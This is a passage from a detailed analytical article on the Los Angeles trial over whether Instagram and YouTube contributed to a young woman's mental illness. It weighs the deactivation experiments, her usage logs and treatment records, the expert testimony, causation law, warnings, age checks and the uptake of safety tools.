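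In 2020, Meta also studied deactivation with the survey company Nielsen, in a study called Project Mercury. The Jakarta Post's *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025) describes the study from school districts' filings in the federal litigation. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. According to the filings, Meta then called off further work and internally blamed the results on the "media narrative" about the company.

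Meta said it had stopped the project because of flaws in the method, as HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression* reported, though a staff member had privately insisted the findings were valid. Meta's objection has some basis, because participants know they have quit, and if they have read that Facebook makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. Allcott and colleagues reduced this problem by having both groups quit for the first week, so everyone knew they were in a study about quitting. Meta could have tried something similar instead of ending the project.

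The Los Angeles jurors may have heard about Project Mercury, but the evidence that they did is poor. According to TechDefused's *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms*, jurors reviewed research linking reduced Facebook use to less depression and anxiety, and the study was later halted. But the article covers a New Mexico trial in the same sentence and doesn't distinguish between the two juries. It is also unclear whether the Los Angeles jurors heard about the Netflix autoplay experiment or the 2020 election study, although both were public before the trial.

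Researchers disagree about what experiments on reducing social media use show. In After Babel's *Mountains of Evidence*, Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, who campaign for limits on children's use, present the research as evidence in a mock civil case and conclude that cutting back improves mental health. Brockmeier, Mertens and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well‐being outcomes*, describe the results of earlier attempts to change people's social media use as mixed. The 2020 election study supports Haidt and Rausch's view that cutting back helps, but its small average gain falls far short of showing that social media explains most depression.

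### Small averages and serious harm

The average effect of quitting is the sum of everyone's gains and losses divided by the number of people. Very different situations can produce the same figure. Each of these would give an average improvement of 0.04 standard deviations, about what the researchers found for Instagram:

- Everyone improves by 0.04, too little for most people to notice.
- 5% of people improve by 0.8, and nobody else changes. An improvement of 0.8 would take someone from the 50th percentile to about the 79th.
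- 10% improve by 0.8, another 10% get worse by 0.4 because they miss their friends, and the rest don't change.

A small average effect, like the weak correlation that Twenge discussed, is consistent with serious harm to a minority, as in the second and third cases. But it is equally consistent with the first case, so it is not evidence that such a minority exists.

If the 5% in the second case had all started out less happy than the typical user, the less happy half of participants would have improved by about 0.08 and the happier half not at all. Allcott and colleagues found no statistically clear difference in improvement between the halves. An experiment of that size had roughly a two-in-three chance of detecting such a gap, so the result is some, but not strong, evidence against the idea. Heavy users did not benefit significantly more than light users either. But in an earlier experiment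 that some of the same researchers ran before the 2018 midterm elections, people who felt worse at the start did benefit more from leaving Facebook.

Splitting users into a happier half and a less happy half is also a crude way to look for a small group. The less happy half could include both a 20-year-old with an eating disorder and a 45-year-old having a bad month. In a better experiment, researchers would recruit people who already struggle to control their use, choose which groups to compare in advance, and add a clinical measure of depression to the three survey questions.

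Quitting for five weeks can't reveal every kind of harm, either. If a girl came to dislike her face at 11 because of Instagram, deleting the app at 20 might not change how she sees it, and the experiment would show no benefit despite the earlier harm. Results from adults also can't settle the effect on children. Teenagers may be more sensitive to other people's approval, which would make quitting more helpful, but a teenager who quits while all her friends stay on the app may also lose more than an adult would.

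## K.G.M.'s own history and the dispute over its cause

The jurors' evidence about K.G.M., a girl in Chico, consisted of her testimony, logs of her use, her treatment records, and the opinions of two psychiatrists, Kara Bagot for K.G.M. and Sonia Krishna for the companies. They needed this evidence because experiments on thousands of adults can't show what happened to one girl. Both sides accepted that she had suffered and needed treatment, but they disagreed about whether Instagram and YouTube had contributed.

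### K.G.M.'s account of her use

K.G.M. began watching YouTube at 6 on an iPod Touch. Duffy and Delouya's *What social media addiction looks like* reports that she watched videos about lip gloss collections and Animal Jam, an online game for children. Her first video, at 8, showed her playing the game as an otter. By 10 she had uploaded 240 videos, roughly two a week, according to Courthouse News' *Plaintiff testifies in landmark social media addiction trial*. She ran nine other accounts to like and comment on them.

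K.G.M. joined Instagram at 9 without telling her mother, who required a password for new apps. Her hand-me-down phone had once had Instagram on it, so she could install the app without the password. Her mother found out three or four years later. By then K.G.M. had 15 accounts, California Insider reports. She opened Instagram when she woke up, after school and late at night. When her mother made her leave the phone in the living room overnight, she took it back after her mother went to bed and returned it before morning, according to eNCA's *US plaintiff decries harmful social media addiction*.

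She blamed particular features for her trouble stopping. She would decide to leave YouTube after one more video, "but then it would autoplay and I would be on for hours." On Instagram, where videos followed one another continuously, she always wanted to see what came next. She once turned notifications off, but turned them back on because she wanted to know who was liking her videos and what people were writing. Some comments were bullying, but she stayed because being off YouTube bothered her more.

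Her testimony about autoplay, the feed and notifications fits Kuhl's rules well because it concerns how long she stayed and what brought her back, but the bullying fits them poorly because other users wrote the comments.

K.G.M. said her anxiety began at about 9, when she was slipping out of bed to use Instagram, and depression soon followed. Self-harm and suicidal thoughts came later. She told the jury that she had lost hobbies, friendships and sleep because of the apps, that her schoolwork had suffered, and that she still couldn't be without the apps.

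K.G.M.'s evidence on beauty filters included the banner of filtered selfies and an Instagram post of her and her friends captioned "We look horrible, just put a filter on it." She said she still spends three to four hours on her appearance each morning. The banner is good evidence that she used filters constantly for a time, but it can't show that they made her dislike her face, because a girl who already disliked her face would have reason to use them just as often.

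K.G.M. testified that she used social media and filters before she began to dislike her looks. But in one of her childhood YouTube videos, she apologized for her "ugly appearance." News reports don't give the video's date. If she recorded it before 2017, when Instagram introduced face-altering effects, she disliked her looks before those effects were available, though not before she used social media.

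### What the usage records cover

Google relied less on K.G.M.'s medical history than Meta did, and more on how little she had used YouTube in recent years, Fortune (2026) reported. Li's main figure was an average of 29 minutes a day over five years. That comes to 29 × 365 × 5 = 52,925 minutes, or about 880 hours. Very different habits would produce the same total:

- 29 minutes every day
- 3.4 hours once a week
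- 2.4 hours a day for one year and nothing in the other four

The last of these patterns would worry many parents, and it is an extreme version of Google's argument that her use fell as she got older. Daily logs could show which pattern is right, but press accounts of Li's opening statement give only averages. If the logs are complete, even the averages show that she didn't spend most of her later teens on YouTube. K.G.M. didn't say that she had, and testified that she now uses it less than she once did.

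Duffy and Delouya report that Li also said K.G.M. had spent "little more than a minute a day" on the features her lawyers called addictive. That is true only of Shorts. Li's own figure for autoplay was 4 minutes and 9 seconds a day, which brings the total to as much as 5 minutes and 23 seconds.

The bigger problem is that the logs are incomplete. They cover only what K.G.M. watched while signed in, and Lanier argued that she often watched without signing in, including during her first two years on YouTube. According to Claims Journal, Li acknowledged that Google had no data from before K.G.M. was about 15, because K.G.M. had deleted her history. The reports don't say when or why she deleted it.

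| K.G.M.'s age | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | Watches YouTube without an account | Her testimony |
| 8 to 10 | Uploads more than 200 videos | Her testimony and the videos |
| 9 | Joins Instagram; anxiety begins | Her testimony |
| 13 | A therapist diagnoses social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder | The therapist's notes and testimony |
| About 15 to 20 | Averages 29 minutes a day on YouTube | Google's logs |
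| 16 | Spends 16.2 hours on Instagram in one day | Instagram's data |

All the reported company figures date from after the therapist's diagnoses, years after K.G.M. says the habit formed. Because logs from her childhood are missing, they can't show whether she watched a lot or a little then. K.G.M. had the burden of proof, so the missing logs could have hurt her case more than Google's. But her uploads show that YouTube was already a large part of her life by age 10, and Li said in his closing argument for Google that she had used it most at 8. The 29-minute figure therefore comes from after her use had peaked, even by Google's account.

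Lanier had a much more striking figure from Instagram's data, which recorded K.G.M. using the app for 16.2 hours on one day in March 2022. When her lawyer asked about that day, she said she had "wanted to be on it all the time" and was afraid of missing something, according to CBS News' *"I wanted to be on it all the time," plaintiff says*. The reports don't explain whether Instagram counted time when the app was open but she wasn't looking at it.

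A figure for the longest day is as selective as an average, because it leaves out all the ordinary days. Lanier said K.G.M. scrolled for hours every day, but the press accounts don't give a daily average for Instagram to compare with Google's. The longest day also came about seven years after she joined, so it suggests how serious the habit had become by age 16 but doesn't show what started it.

Neither set of logs covers TikTok, which accounted for 71% of the likes, comments and shares in the count that Schmidt showed the jury. K.G.M. had testified before trial that TikTok's endless scrolling made the app addictive and interfered with her sleep, according to Kuhl's November 2025 order in Los Angeles Superior Court. Some of the harm that K.G.M. attributed to endless feeds may therefore have come from TikTok, whose owner had already settled.

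### Conflict at home

Meta's lawyers argued that K.G.M.'s illnesses came from her family and school life. Her lawyers had asked Kuhl to keep some of the family evidence from the jury as irrelevant and prejudicial, Bloomberg Government reported. Meta replied that the evidence was relevant to the central question of how her mental health had suffered, and the jurors heard a good deal of it.

K.G.M.'s father moved out when she was three and was not always part of her life afterward. The companies described her mother as sometimes loving and sometimes physically and emotionally abusive. Phyllis Jones, who cross-examined K.G.M. for Meta, played recordings of her mother screaming at her. Earlier that day, K.G.M. had said she would no longer call her mother's behavior abuse, but she then agreed that her mother had been abusive around the time K.G.M. was in sixth grade and harming herself.

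Jones also offered another explanation for K.G.M.'s dislike of her appearance. K.G.M. accepted that her mother's remarks had at times lowered her self-esteem, and that the way her father talked about women's bodies had affected how she saw herself. She had also struggled with a learning disability, bullying at school and the serious illness of a close relative, any of which could make a child anxious or depressed even without a phone.

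Huamani and Ortutay reported that Jones pointed K.G.M. to the transcript of her 2025 deposition nearly 20 times, many of them over whether something in her family had affected her mental health. At trial K.G.M. tended to say that it had little or no effect, while in the deposition she had often said the opposite. She explained that she "may have misspoke at times" in the deposition. She also said that she had dramatized fights with her mother on social media to get attention, and that her mother was usually shouting about chores.

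These changes hurt her credibility, because they all helped her case. Yuan (2026), in *Jury in Calif. social media trial to grapple with adolescent thinking, expression*, asked whether a plaintiff who had exaggerated mistreatment at home might also be exaggerating the harm from the apps. But Meta had a similar problem, since it wanted the jury to believe what K.G.M. had said about her mother and doubt what she said about Instagram. She had also said in her pretrial testimony that social media had "contributed to" her anxiety and depression, so jurors who preferred that testimony to her trial testimony would still have evidence that the apps played a part. The recordings are better evidence than either version, although a few clips can't show how often the shouting happened.

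Testimony from two staff members at K.G.M.'s high school supported Meta's case. In recorded depositions, a vice principal and a counselor described disciplinary incidents and K.G.M.'s complaints about home, but neither recalled social media being an issue (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Plaintiff Rests, Defense Begins Presenting Evidence in Social Media Addiction Trial*). The counselor said K.G.M. often talked about being stressed by her mother and hoped to attend a college with a dormitory so she could leave home.

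K.G.M. had testified that she scrolled at school and that teachers sometimes told her off for it. Both accounts could be true, because a counselor hears mainly about problems that students or teachers raise. But if her phone use had seriously disrupted her high school years, it is somewhat surprising that neither of them remembered it.

### Earlier statements and the medical records

In his opening, Li told jurors that K.G.M., her father and her therapist had all said she was not addicted. K.G.M.'s statement deserves the most attention because she made it under oath, saying in 2025 that she did not consider herself an addict at the time. At trial she said that she had been addicted to YouTube in the past, which is compatible with her earlier statement if she had recovered by 2025. The two statements are harder to reconcile with her testimony that social media in general still consumes her.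 Her father had less opportunity to observe her habits because he had left the household when she was small.

Li also stacked three large boxes holding about 10,000 pages of medical records in front of the jury. According to Fortune (2026), he said the pages contained no example of K.G.M. being addicted to YouTube. Their only reference to the site was a note that she had used a video to help her sleep when she felt anxious. Schmidt said that K.G.M. had been through more than 260 treatment sessions, and that no more than 20 of the records mentioned social media, favorably or unfavorably.

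K.G.M. told the jury that she had never raised overuse with her therapists because she didn't want to quit the apps entirely and thought they would tell her to. In his closing, Lanier added that she had been afraid of losing her phone, according to WTOP's *Lawyers in landmark social media addiction trial make final appeals* (2026). Her explanation is believable, since people often hide habits they don't want to give up, but it also makes her claim hard to test, because her lawyers could treat either mentioning overuse or keeping quiet about it as a sign of addiction.

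The count also overstates Meta's case if it treats every entry about a fight at home as evidence of a family cause. K.G.M. said that most of her arguments with her mother were about her phone, and a therapist who treated her for five years remembered the same. An entry about a fight might therefore be partly about Instagram without naming it. On the other hand, a mother and daughter who already get on badly may fight over a phone as they would over anything else, and the records can't always show whether the bad relationship or the fights over the phone came first.

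### Krishna's opinion that she used the apps to cope

Krishna interviewed K.G.M. for three hours and reviewed more than 200 medical records going back to early childhood. She accepted that K.G.M. had had a period of "heavy use" but did not think she was addicted. Luciano-Adams reports that Krishna blamed K.G.M.'s illnesses on inherited risk, learning disorders, a volatile family life, trouble with other children, and bullying online and off. Krishna thought K.G.M. had turned to the apps to cope with these problems and would have developed the same illnesses without using them.

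Part of this opinion depends on when K.G.M.'s anxiety began. Krishna said it began before K.G.M. used social media, while K.G.M. said it began when she was about 9. The reports don't include the age Krishna had in mind. Anxiety at 5 would have come before both apps, but anxiety at 8 would have come before only Instagram, since K.G.M. had started watching YouTube two years earlier. Her learning disorders, which are distinct from anxiety, are better documented because she had those diagnoses from kindergarten.

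Krishna also said that K.G.M. had no impairment in her functioning because she "was able to attend school every day." Attendance is a low standard, since a student can attend every day and still spend the lesson watching videos, as K.G.M. said she did.

Her point about treatment was better. K.G.M.'s grades improved in high school once someone addressed her learning disabilities, and according to Krishna, none of K.G.M.'s therapists tried an intervention for social media. If her grades improved without a change in how she used the apps, the apps were probably not the main thing holding them back. The improvement is weaker evidence about the cause of her social anxiety and body dysmorphia, which she told the jury she still had.

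Lanier questioned Krishna's fee of $1,000 an hour and read from the transcript of her interview with K.G.M., according to Daily Journal's *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool* (2026). Krishna had asked whether difficulties with friends and school led K.G.M. to seek friends on social media, and Lanier accused Krishna of telling K.G.M. to call it a coping mechanism. Krishna replied that she had also asked many open-ended questions.

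The fee matters little, because both sides hired experts. The leading question is a fair criticism of the interview, but the idea that K.G.M. used her phone to cope didn't depend on it. Schmidt had told jurors in February that K.G.M. called phone time a coping mechanism that let her "avoid everything." One of her therapists also used the term.

A person can use something to cope and still become addicted to it. Someone who starts drinking after a divorce may be coping at first and dependent two years later. K.G.M.'s experts made this argument when they called her use a "maladaptive coping mechanism" that had become an illness in itself. To rebut it, Krishna needed to show that the apps had left K.G.M. no worse off than she would have been without them, which is harder than showing why she first turned to them.

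### The people who treated her

Victoria Burke treated K.G.M. for about six months in 2019, when K.G.M. was 13 and Burke was a trainee therapist for a school district. Burke first diagnosed generalized anxiety disorder, then changed the diagnosis to social phobia and body dysmorphic disorder. Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist's testimony* (2026) reports that Burke drew no conclusion about whether social media had directly caused these conditions. But under cross-examination, she said she believed it was a "contributing factor."

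Burke testified that K.G.M.'s social media and her sense of self were closely related, and that what happened online could "make or break her mood." When a classmate took unfiltered photos of her, K.G.M. broke down crying. Burke once asked her to imagine a "miracle day" on which her life was as good as it could be, and K.G.M. answered that she would be prettier.

Meta's lawyer spent about three hours going through Burke's notes, which contained much more about in-person bullying, school and family than about apps. In most of the entries on social media, K.G.M. said that she had no place at home, at school or among her peers, but had a place to be seen online. Those entries support Meta's view that the apps comforted her. They also show how much she depended on the apps for approval, which would make a bad day online more painful.

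Burke's testimony is among the best evidence for K.G.M. because Burke saw her as a young teenager, four years before the lawsuit, and had no stake in the result. But Burke never assessed how long K.G.M. spent on the apps each day. K.G.M. also often complained to her about online bullying by peers, so the "contributing factor" may have been partly what other children wrote, for which the companies were not liable under Kuhl's instruction.

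Alison Pratt, a family therapist, began treating K.G.M., then 14, in 2020. In a recorded deposition, Pratt described many causes of K.G.M.'s difficulties: the ordinary pressures of being a teenage girl, the isolation of the pandemic, family relationships, trouble at school and with other children, cyberbullying, and social media use. If Luciano-Adams's account follows Pratt's wording, the testimony helps K.G.M., because Pratt listed social media use separately from cyberbullying.

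Each side could cite a session from 2021. In January, K.G.M. told Pratt about school, having no friends, her family and the pandemic, but did not mention social media. In April, she reported panic attacks and named social media and her family as causes. Pratt thought relying too heavily on social media could delay a young person's development, but had no opinion on whether it had delayed K.G.M.'s.

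On March 11, jurors heard the deposition of a psychiatrist who had treated K.G.M. years earlier. The psychiatrist thought K.G.M.'s struggles came primarily from "significant" family conflict rather than from Instagram or YouTube, according to Daily Journal's *Social media addiction trial nears close as psychiatrist cites family conflict* (2026). Of all the testimony from people who had treated her, this probably helped the companies most, because the psychiatrist, like Burke, had formed an opinion while caring for her.

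As the trial ended, Meta's spokesperson said that none of K.G.M.'s therapists had "identified social media as the cause." That appears to be accurate, but Burke and Pratt had both called social media one cause among several, and the jury only had to find that it contributed.

### Bagot's opinion and the vulnerable child

Schmidt pointed out that Bagot was the only doctor to conclude from K.G.M.'s medical records that she was addicted to social media, and that Bagot had spent only a few hours with her, while others had spent hundreds. Bagot answered that the records contained the criteria for addiction, if not the word, and "numerous references" to problematic use. Twenty records are few among 260 sessions, but they could be enough to describe the symptoms, depending largely on what they recorded. The press accounts don't identify the ones she relied on.

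Bagot also relied on K.G.M.'s testimony that she kept returning to the apps despite the bullying. Bagot said that going back to something harmful is a hallmark of addiction. But many lonely children also go back to where they are bullied because the friends they want are there, so this behavior isn't enough for a diagnosis without the failed attempts to stop and the nights of lost sleep.

Bagot compared YouTube to a machete cutting through a jungle, Luciano-Adams reports. She said it had "cleared the path" for other addictions to take hold more easily. This opinion was important to the case against YouTube because, if the platform had done its damage by the time K.G.M. was 9, her light use in her later teens, including her average at 18, would be irrelevant.

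But the theory is hard to check in one person. It predicts that K.G.M. would have found Instagram easier to resist if she had never watched YouTube, which nobody can observe. The viewing history that could have shown how her early habit grew is also missing.

Bagot said that family stress, other children and trouble at school had not contributed to the addiction, which came "simply" from using social media. Over time, she said, the stress and the social media use had interacted to make K.G.M.'s illnesses worse, "like a snowball rolling down a hill." The snowball is a reasonable picture of how causes can feed one another, but Bagot's claim that stress played no part in the addiction itself is much less convincing. Lembke had told the same jury that a child without support at home would naturally turn to something soothing, and Meta's own Project Myst had linked stressful events to trouble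 moderating social media use.

In his closing, Lanier compared Instagram and YouTube to lions that pick out the weakest gazelle, according to *Jury Hears Closing Arguments in Social Media Addiction Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). He argued that K.G.M.'s painful childhood did not excuse the companies, because it had only made her easier to catch. *Social Media 'Lions' Hunted Plaintiff Like Gazelle, Jury Told* (Clough, 2026) reports that he urged jurors not to accept the defense's focus on that childhood.

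The law generally supports him on this point. A careless driver who hits a man with brittle bones has to pay for the fracture, even if a healthier man would only have been bruised. But the driver can still argue that the bone was already broken, which was essentially Meta's defense. Evidence of a hard childhood fits both arguments, because it makes it more likely that the apps could harm K.G.M. and also more likely that she would have become ill anyway.

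### What the substantial factor test required

K.G.M. had to show that the apps more likely than not contributed to her illnesses, but not that they were the main cause. The notes to the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), the standard jury instruction on substantial factors, quote decisions holding that even a very minor force counts if it does cause harm. Judges can adapt the standard wording to a case.

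A companion instruction, Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 431. Causation* (2025), covers cases with several possible causes, like K.G.M.'s. A negligent company is still responsible when someone or something else also played a substantial part. Jurors could therefore accept nearly everything they had heard about K.G.M.'s family and TikTok and still find against both companies.

In his opening, Schmidt asked whether K.G.M.'s life would be "completely different" without Instagram. That overstated what she had to prove, because she could win by showing that her depression would have been milder. In his closing he asked, "If you took Instagram away, would anything be different?", as Courthouse News reported. That question is much closer to the standard jury instruction, which has an optional sentence excluding harm that would have happened anyway.

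Even the second version removes too much. The notes define "conduct" as the careless act itself, so jurors had to ask how K.G.M.'s life would have differed if Instagram had been carefully designed, not if she had had no Instagram at all. This made her case harder to prove, because a carefully designed Instagram could still have shown her idealized faces and given her classmates a place to bully her.

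Whether jurors count making an illness worse as harm can change the outcome, as an invented example shows. Suppose that, of 100 girls with childhoods like K.G.M.'s, 60 become depressed when they use the apps as the companies built them, and only 40 would have become depressed with safer designs. If the safer designs would have made nobody worse off, the careless design caused 20 of the 60 cases. The chance that any one depressed girl is among those 20 is one in three, which is not enough to win. But suppose the design also made depression more severe in 15 of the 40 girls who would have become depressed anyway. Then it harmed 35 of the 60, or 58%, and a girl picked at random from the 60 was probably harmed by it.

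Nobody knows the real numbers, and the jury had evidence about K.G.M. that it would not have about a random member of the group. Her testimony about autoplay and late-night alerts was evidence that the design had affected her, but inconsistencies with her deposition made that testimony less reliable.

The optional sentence doesn't apply when several causes operate at once and each alone would have caused the same harm. If K.G.M.'s home life alone would have made her just as depressed, and the apps alone would have too, a court can treat both as substantial factors. News reports don't say whether Kuhl included the sentence in her instructions.

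### Why no record could settle the cause

Complete YouTube logs from 2012 onward would have shown how much K.G.M. watched as a child and how often autoplay started the next video. Therapists could have asked her every week how long she had slept and how long she had spent on each app. Such records would have narrowed the dispute, but they could not have shown how she would have fared without the design features. In the reported evidence, no one who treated her separated the effects of those features from the effects of the posts, the bullying, or the pleasure of being noticed.

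K.G.M.'s childhood came closest to an experiment when her mother took the phone away. Besides the panic over likes, K.G.M. said she felt as if a huge part of her was missing. Lembke would call that withdrawal, but K.G.M. may also have been upset because her mother had cut her off from her friends in the middle of a fight. To tell the two apart, someone would have had to track her mood and sleep while she went several weeks without the phone, and no account of the trial mentions a break that long.

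## Warnings, age limits and safety tools

To win her failure-to-warn claim, K.G.M. had to prove that a warning would have made a difference. The main evidence for this was her mother's statement that she would never have given her daughter a phone if she had known what social media could do to a child.

### What the family saw

Meta and Google did not dispute several facts about warnings when they asked Kuhl to decide the case without a jury. According to the November 2025 Los Angeles Superior Court order refusing their request, neither K.G.M. nor her mother had ever seen a warning about Instagram's safety. The mother learned of the dangers from the television program *60 Minutes*, long after her daughter had started using the apps.

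Meta replied that K.G.M. had not read Instagram's terms of service before she opened her accounts. Google argued that she had no evidence that any warning would have prevented her injuries. Kuhl left both points to the jury. She noted that K.G.M. was not asking for another paragraph in the terms of service, and that the plaintiffs' expert wanted warnings to be "large" and "prominently placed."

K.G.M. skipped the terms of service, as almost everyone does, but she might still have noticed a message that filled the screen. She would probably have tapped past it, since at 9 she wanted Instagram badly enough to get around a password, and she hid her use from her therapists because she thought they would tell her to quit. The claim was therefore stronger if the warning was meant for her mother.

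K.G.M.'s lawyers ran out of time to call her mother to testify, Luciano-Adams reports, so on March 6 they read jurors part of the mother's 2025 deposition instead. Asked whether supervising her daughter's social media use was her job, the mother had answered, "I just wouldn't think it would be an issue," and added that she had only recently learned how to text. She said she had no idea of the damage social media could do to children.

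*Lawyers argue that Instagram and YouTube intentionally addicted and harmed teen* reports that Schmidt gave jurors a reason to be cautious about the family's motives by citing testimony from Pratt, one of K.G.M.'s therapists. K.G.M. had told Pratt that she was suing because "her mother wanted her to" and had mentioned that she might receive money. This doesn't make the mother's account of what she would have done false, but it does mean that she had wanted the lawsuit.

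Even if K.G.M.'s mother was truthful, she could not be sure that a warning would have worked. She would have had to see it, believe it, act on it and succeed. If each step had an independent 80% chance, all four would happen only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41), which is below the "more likely than not" standard that K.G.M. had to meet. Jurors who believed the mother could treat it as nearly certain that she would have believed the warning and acted on it, which would raise the chance to about 64%.

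The first step was a problem for the case against Instagram because K.G.M. used it in secret. A warning inside the app would have reached her but not her mother, so Meta would have had to warn parents elsewhere, such as in advertising or on the app's download page. The last step was harder to prove against YouTube. K.G.M. began watching on an iPod Touch at 6, so to keep her off YouTube, her mother would have had to take away the iPod as well as refuse her a phone.

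### How a child under 13 could get in

Instagram's minimum age of 13 follows the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, a federal law that requires a parent's consent before a company collects a younger child's data. The requirement generally applies to a service aimed at the general public only when the company actually knows that a user is under 13, so a company that doesn't ask users' ages has fewer obligations under the law.

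Arturo Béjar, the former Facebook engineering leader, made a similar accusation in August 2026 at a federal trial in Oakland, where four states were suing Meta over child safety. He testified that Instagram took a "don't ask, don't tell" approach to users under 13 (Ortutay, 2026). According to The Edge Singapore, Zuckerberg had given the Los Angeles jurors a more innocent explanation, that Meta had debated the "privacy sensitivity" of asking people for their birthdates.

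*Takeaways*, by Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, reports that Instagram only asked new users to confirm that they were over 13 until December 2019, when it began asking for their date of birth, and that in August 2021 it started asking existing users who had never given one. K.G.M. said she saw no age verification prompt when she joined at 9. She turned 20 in November 2025, according to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg testimony looms in social media addiction trial*, so she was 14 at the first change and 15 at the second.

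A birthdate field might not have stopped the plaintiff, since she picked a random age on YouTube. She also watched YouTube without an account for her first two years on the site. An age check at sign-up can keep a child from uploading videos under her own name, but it doesn't stop a 6-year-old from watching without an account.

Lanier asked Zuckerberg whether he expected a 9-year-old "to read all of the fine print", IBTimes UK reports. Zuckerberg answered that being allowed to do something was different from not having been caught, according to TheWrap's *Mark Zuckerberg Defends Instagram Age Checks at Landmark Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026). That is true, but in saying so he conceded that the rule by itself protected few children.

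Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, told Zuckerberg and other executives in an email that "we have age limits which are unenforced (unenforceable?)". He added that having different policies for Instagram and Facebook made it "difficult to claim we are doing all we can," according to InDaily Qld's *Zuckerberg denies at trial that Instagram targets kids* (2026). Clegg joined the company in October 2018, when K.G.M. was 12, so his email isn't evidence of what executives knew when she signed up.

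The date of Meta's estimate of 4 million users under 13 matters for the same reason. Duffy, Delouya and Miracle, like other reporters, date the document to 2015, but TheWrap, relying on the Los Angeles Times, dates it to 2018. It may be a 2018 document about users in 2015. If so, Meta may not have had the figure when K.G.M. joined, although it still waited another year or so before asking new users for their birthdates.

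Zuckerberg told the jury that phone makers should verify ages, because app developers find it hard. A parent could then enter a child's age just once, and it would apply to every app. Kuhl had already ruled out liability for failing to verify ages, so this dispute mattered mainly to the warnings claim. If Meta knew that many children were getting past its age limit, it could not reasonably treat the limit as a substitute for warning their parents.

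### How the mother's controls failed

K.G.M.'s mother required a password for new apps, but Duffy and Delouya report that K.G.M. got past it because her hand-me-down phone had once had Instagram on it. According to the lawsuit, her mother also used another company's software to block social media. Lanier told the jury that the mother's parental controls had failed: "The moment Kaley was locked into the machine, her mom was locked out." The reports don't name the blocking software or explain how K.G.M. got past it.

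These efforts are hard to reconcile with the deposition, in which the mother said she had not known that her daughter was on the apps. She may have set the password as a general precaution and tried the blocking software only after she found out, about three or four years later. But according to the complaint, she had forbidden social media from the start. If so, she already suspected some danger, and the companies could argue that a warning would have told her little. K.G.M.'s lawyers could answer that she tried to block the apps on a vague suspicion and would have tried harder if she had known the risks.

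Brooke Istook, an online-safety expert and K.G.M.'s last witness, testified that the companies had made it harder for parents to supervise their children. She said Meta knew by 2015 that teenagers were using secondary accounts, or "finstas," to hide from their parents, and that it then started a project to increase the number of these accounts by showing teenagers how to create them and switch between them.

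If Istook described the project correctly, it is some of the strongest evidence in this part of the case. Kuhl had ruled that multiple accounts could support a claim, and K.G.M. had 15 by the time her mother discovered them. But account switching also helps adults who run a business page or keep a separate account for a hobby, so Meta could have promoted it without intending to undermine parents' supervision. K.G.M. said she made extra accounts to like her own posts, which is a different purpose from hiding her activity from her mother.

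### Tools that came too late for her childhood

In his opening statement, Schmidt showed jurors some of Instagram's newer tools, including a "sleep mode" that silences notifications and an option to avoid upsetting content. YouTube pointed to its viewing timers and break reminders. The table shows when the main tools launched and how old K.G.M. was at the time.

| Tool | Launch | K.G.M.'s age | Reported use by teenagers |
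|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube Kids, a separate app for young children | 2015 | 9 | No figure |
| YouTube break reminders | 2018 | 12 | No figure |
| YouTube accounts supervised by a parent | 2021 | 15 | No figure |
| YouTube autoplay off by default for ages 13 to 17 | 2021 | 15 | Automatic |
| Instagram's Take a Break reminders | December 2021 | 16 | 1.8% at one point |
| Instagram supervision by parents | 2022 | 16 | No figure |
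| Instagram's Quiet Mode, which silences alerts | 2023 | 17 | 8.7% at one point |
| Instagram Teen Accounts | September 2024 | 18 | Automatic |

YouTube Kids was the only one of these available when K.G.M. was in elementary school. By then she had been watching the main site for about three years and was posting her own videos, which YouTube Kids doesn't let children do. YouTube's 2019 chart listed the target ages for YouTube Kids as 4 to 7.

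Some later protections depend on the age a user enters. YouTube will not automatically turn autoplay off for a child who enters an adult's birthdate. Meta says it now uses artificial intelligence to put suspected teenagers into Teen Accounts even when they claim to be adults. Those accounts limit who can contact teenagers, what they see and how long they spend on the app, and users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen the settings, according to Meta's *Instagram Teen Accounts*. Teen Accounts would not have helped K.G.M. at 9, because Instagram's rules barred children her age from the app.

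### How few teenagers used them

The figures for Take a Break and Quiet Mode come from internal documents shown at the Oakland trial, according to eNCA's *Instagram chief admits touting teen safety tool* (2026). K.G.M.'s jury in Los Angeles had returned its verdict five months earlier. MLex (2026) reports that many of the Oakland documents had not been evidence in the earlier trials, so that jury probably never saw these figures.

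When Instagram launched Take a Break, Mosseri wrote in a blog post that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. This could be true even though almost nobody used the feature. If 20 out of 1,000 teenagers turn on the reminders and 18 keep them on, 90% of those who set them have kept them, but only 1.8% of all the teenagers are using them. *Instagram head Adam Mosseri testifies in defense of Meta* (Michigan Public, 2026) reports that Mosseri agreed Meta had never disclosed the share of all teenagers who used the reminders, and that parents had no way of knowing it.

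Many teenagers had never heard of the tools. According to an internal Meta document, 33% knew of Take a Break and 44% knew of "Quiet Time", presumably Quiet Mode. More publicity would have helped, but most teenagers who knew about the tools still left them off. If the awareness surveys date from about the same time as the figures for use, about 5% of the teenagers who knew of Take a Break used it (1.8 ÷ 33), and about 20% of those who knew of Quiet Mode used it (8.7 ÷ 44).

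Making a tool the default avoids this problem, because people rarely change their settings. George Volichenko, a data scientist on Instagram's well-being team in 2022 and 2023, testified in Oakland that his team had wanted to turn on Take a Break automatically for younger teenagers. Ortutay's *Kid safety trial hears Instagram chief's frustration over safety feature* (2026) reports that managers refused because "the tradeoff to core metrics was not desirable." Those metrics measured how long and how often people used Meta's apps. eNCA reports that he made the same complaint about Quiet Mode and said automatic settings would have caused a "notable negative impact" on engagement.

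If Volichenko is right, Meta expected the tools to reduce use when enough teenagers had them on, and held back partly for that reason. Mosseri answered that Meta had many other safety features and that the low early figures became "entirely moot" once Take a Break was on by default. But Meta made it the default nearly three years after launching it, and after the states had sued. The default also guarantees only that more teenagers will see the reminders, and they may still keep scrolling.

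### What a later tool can prove

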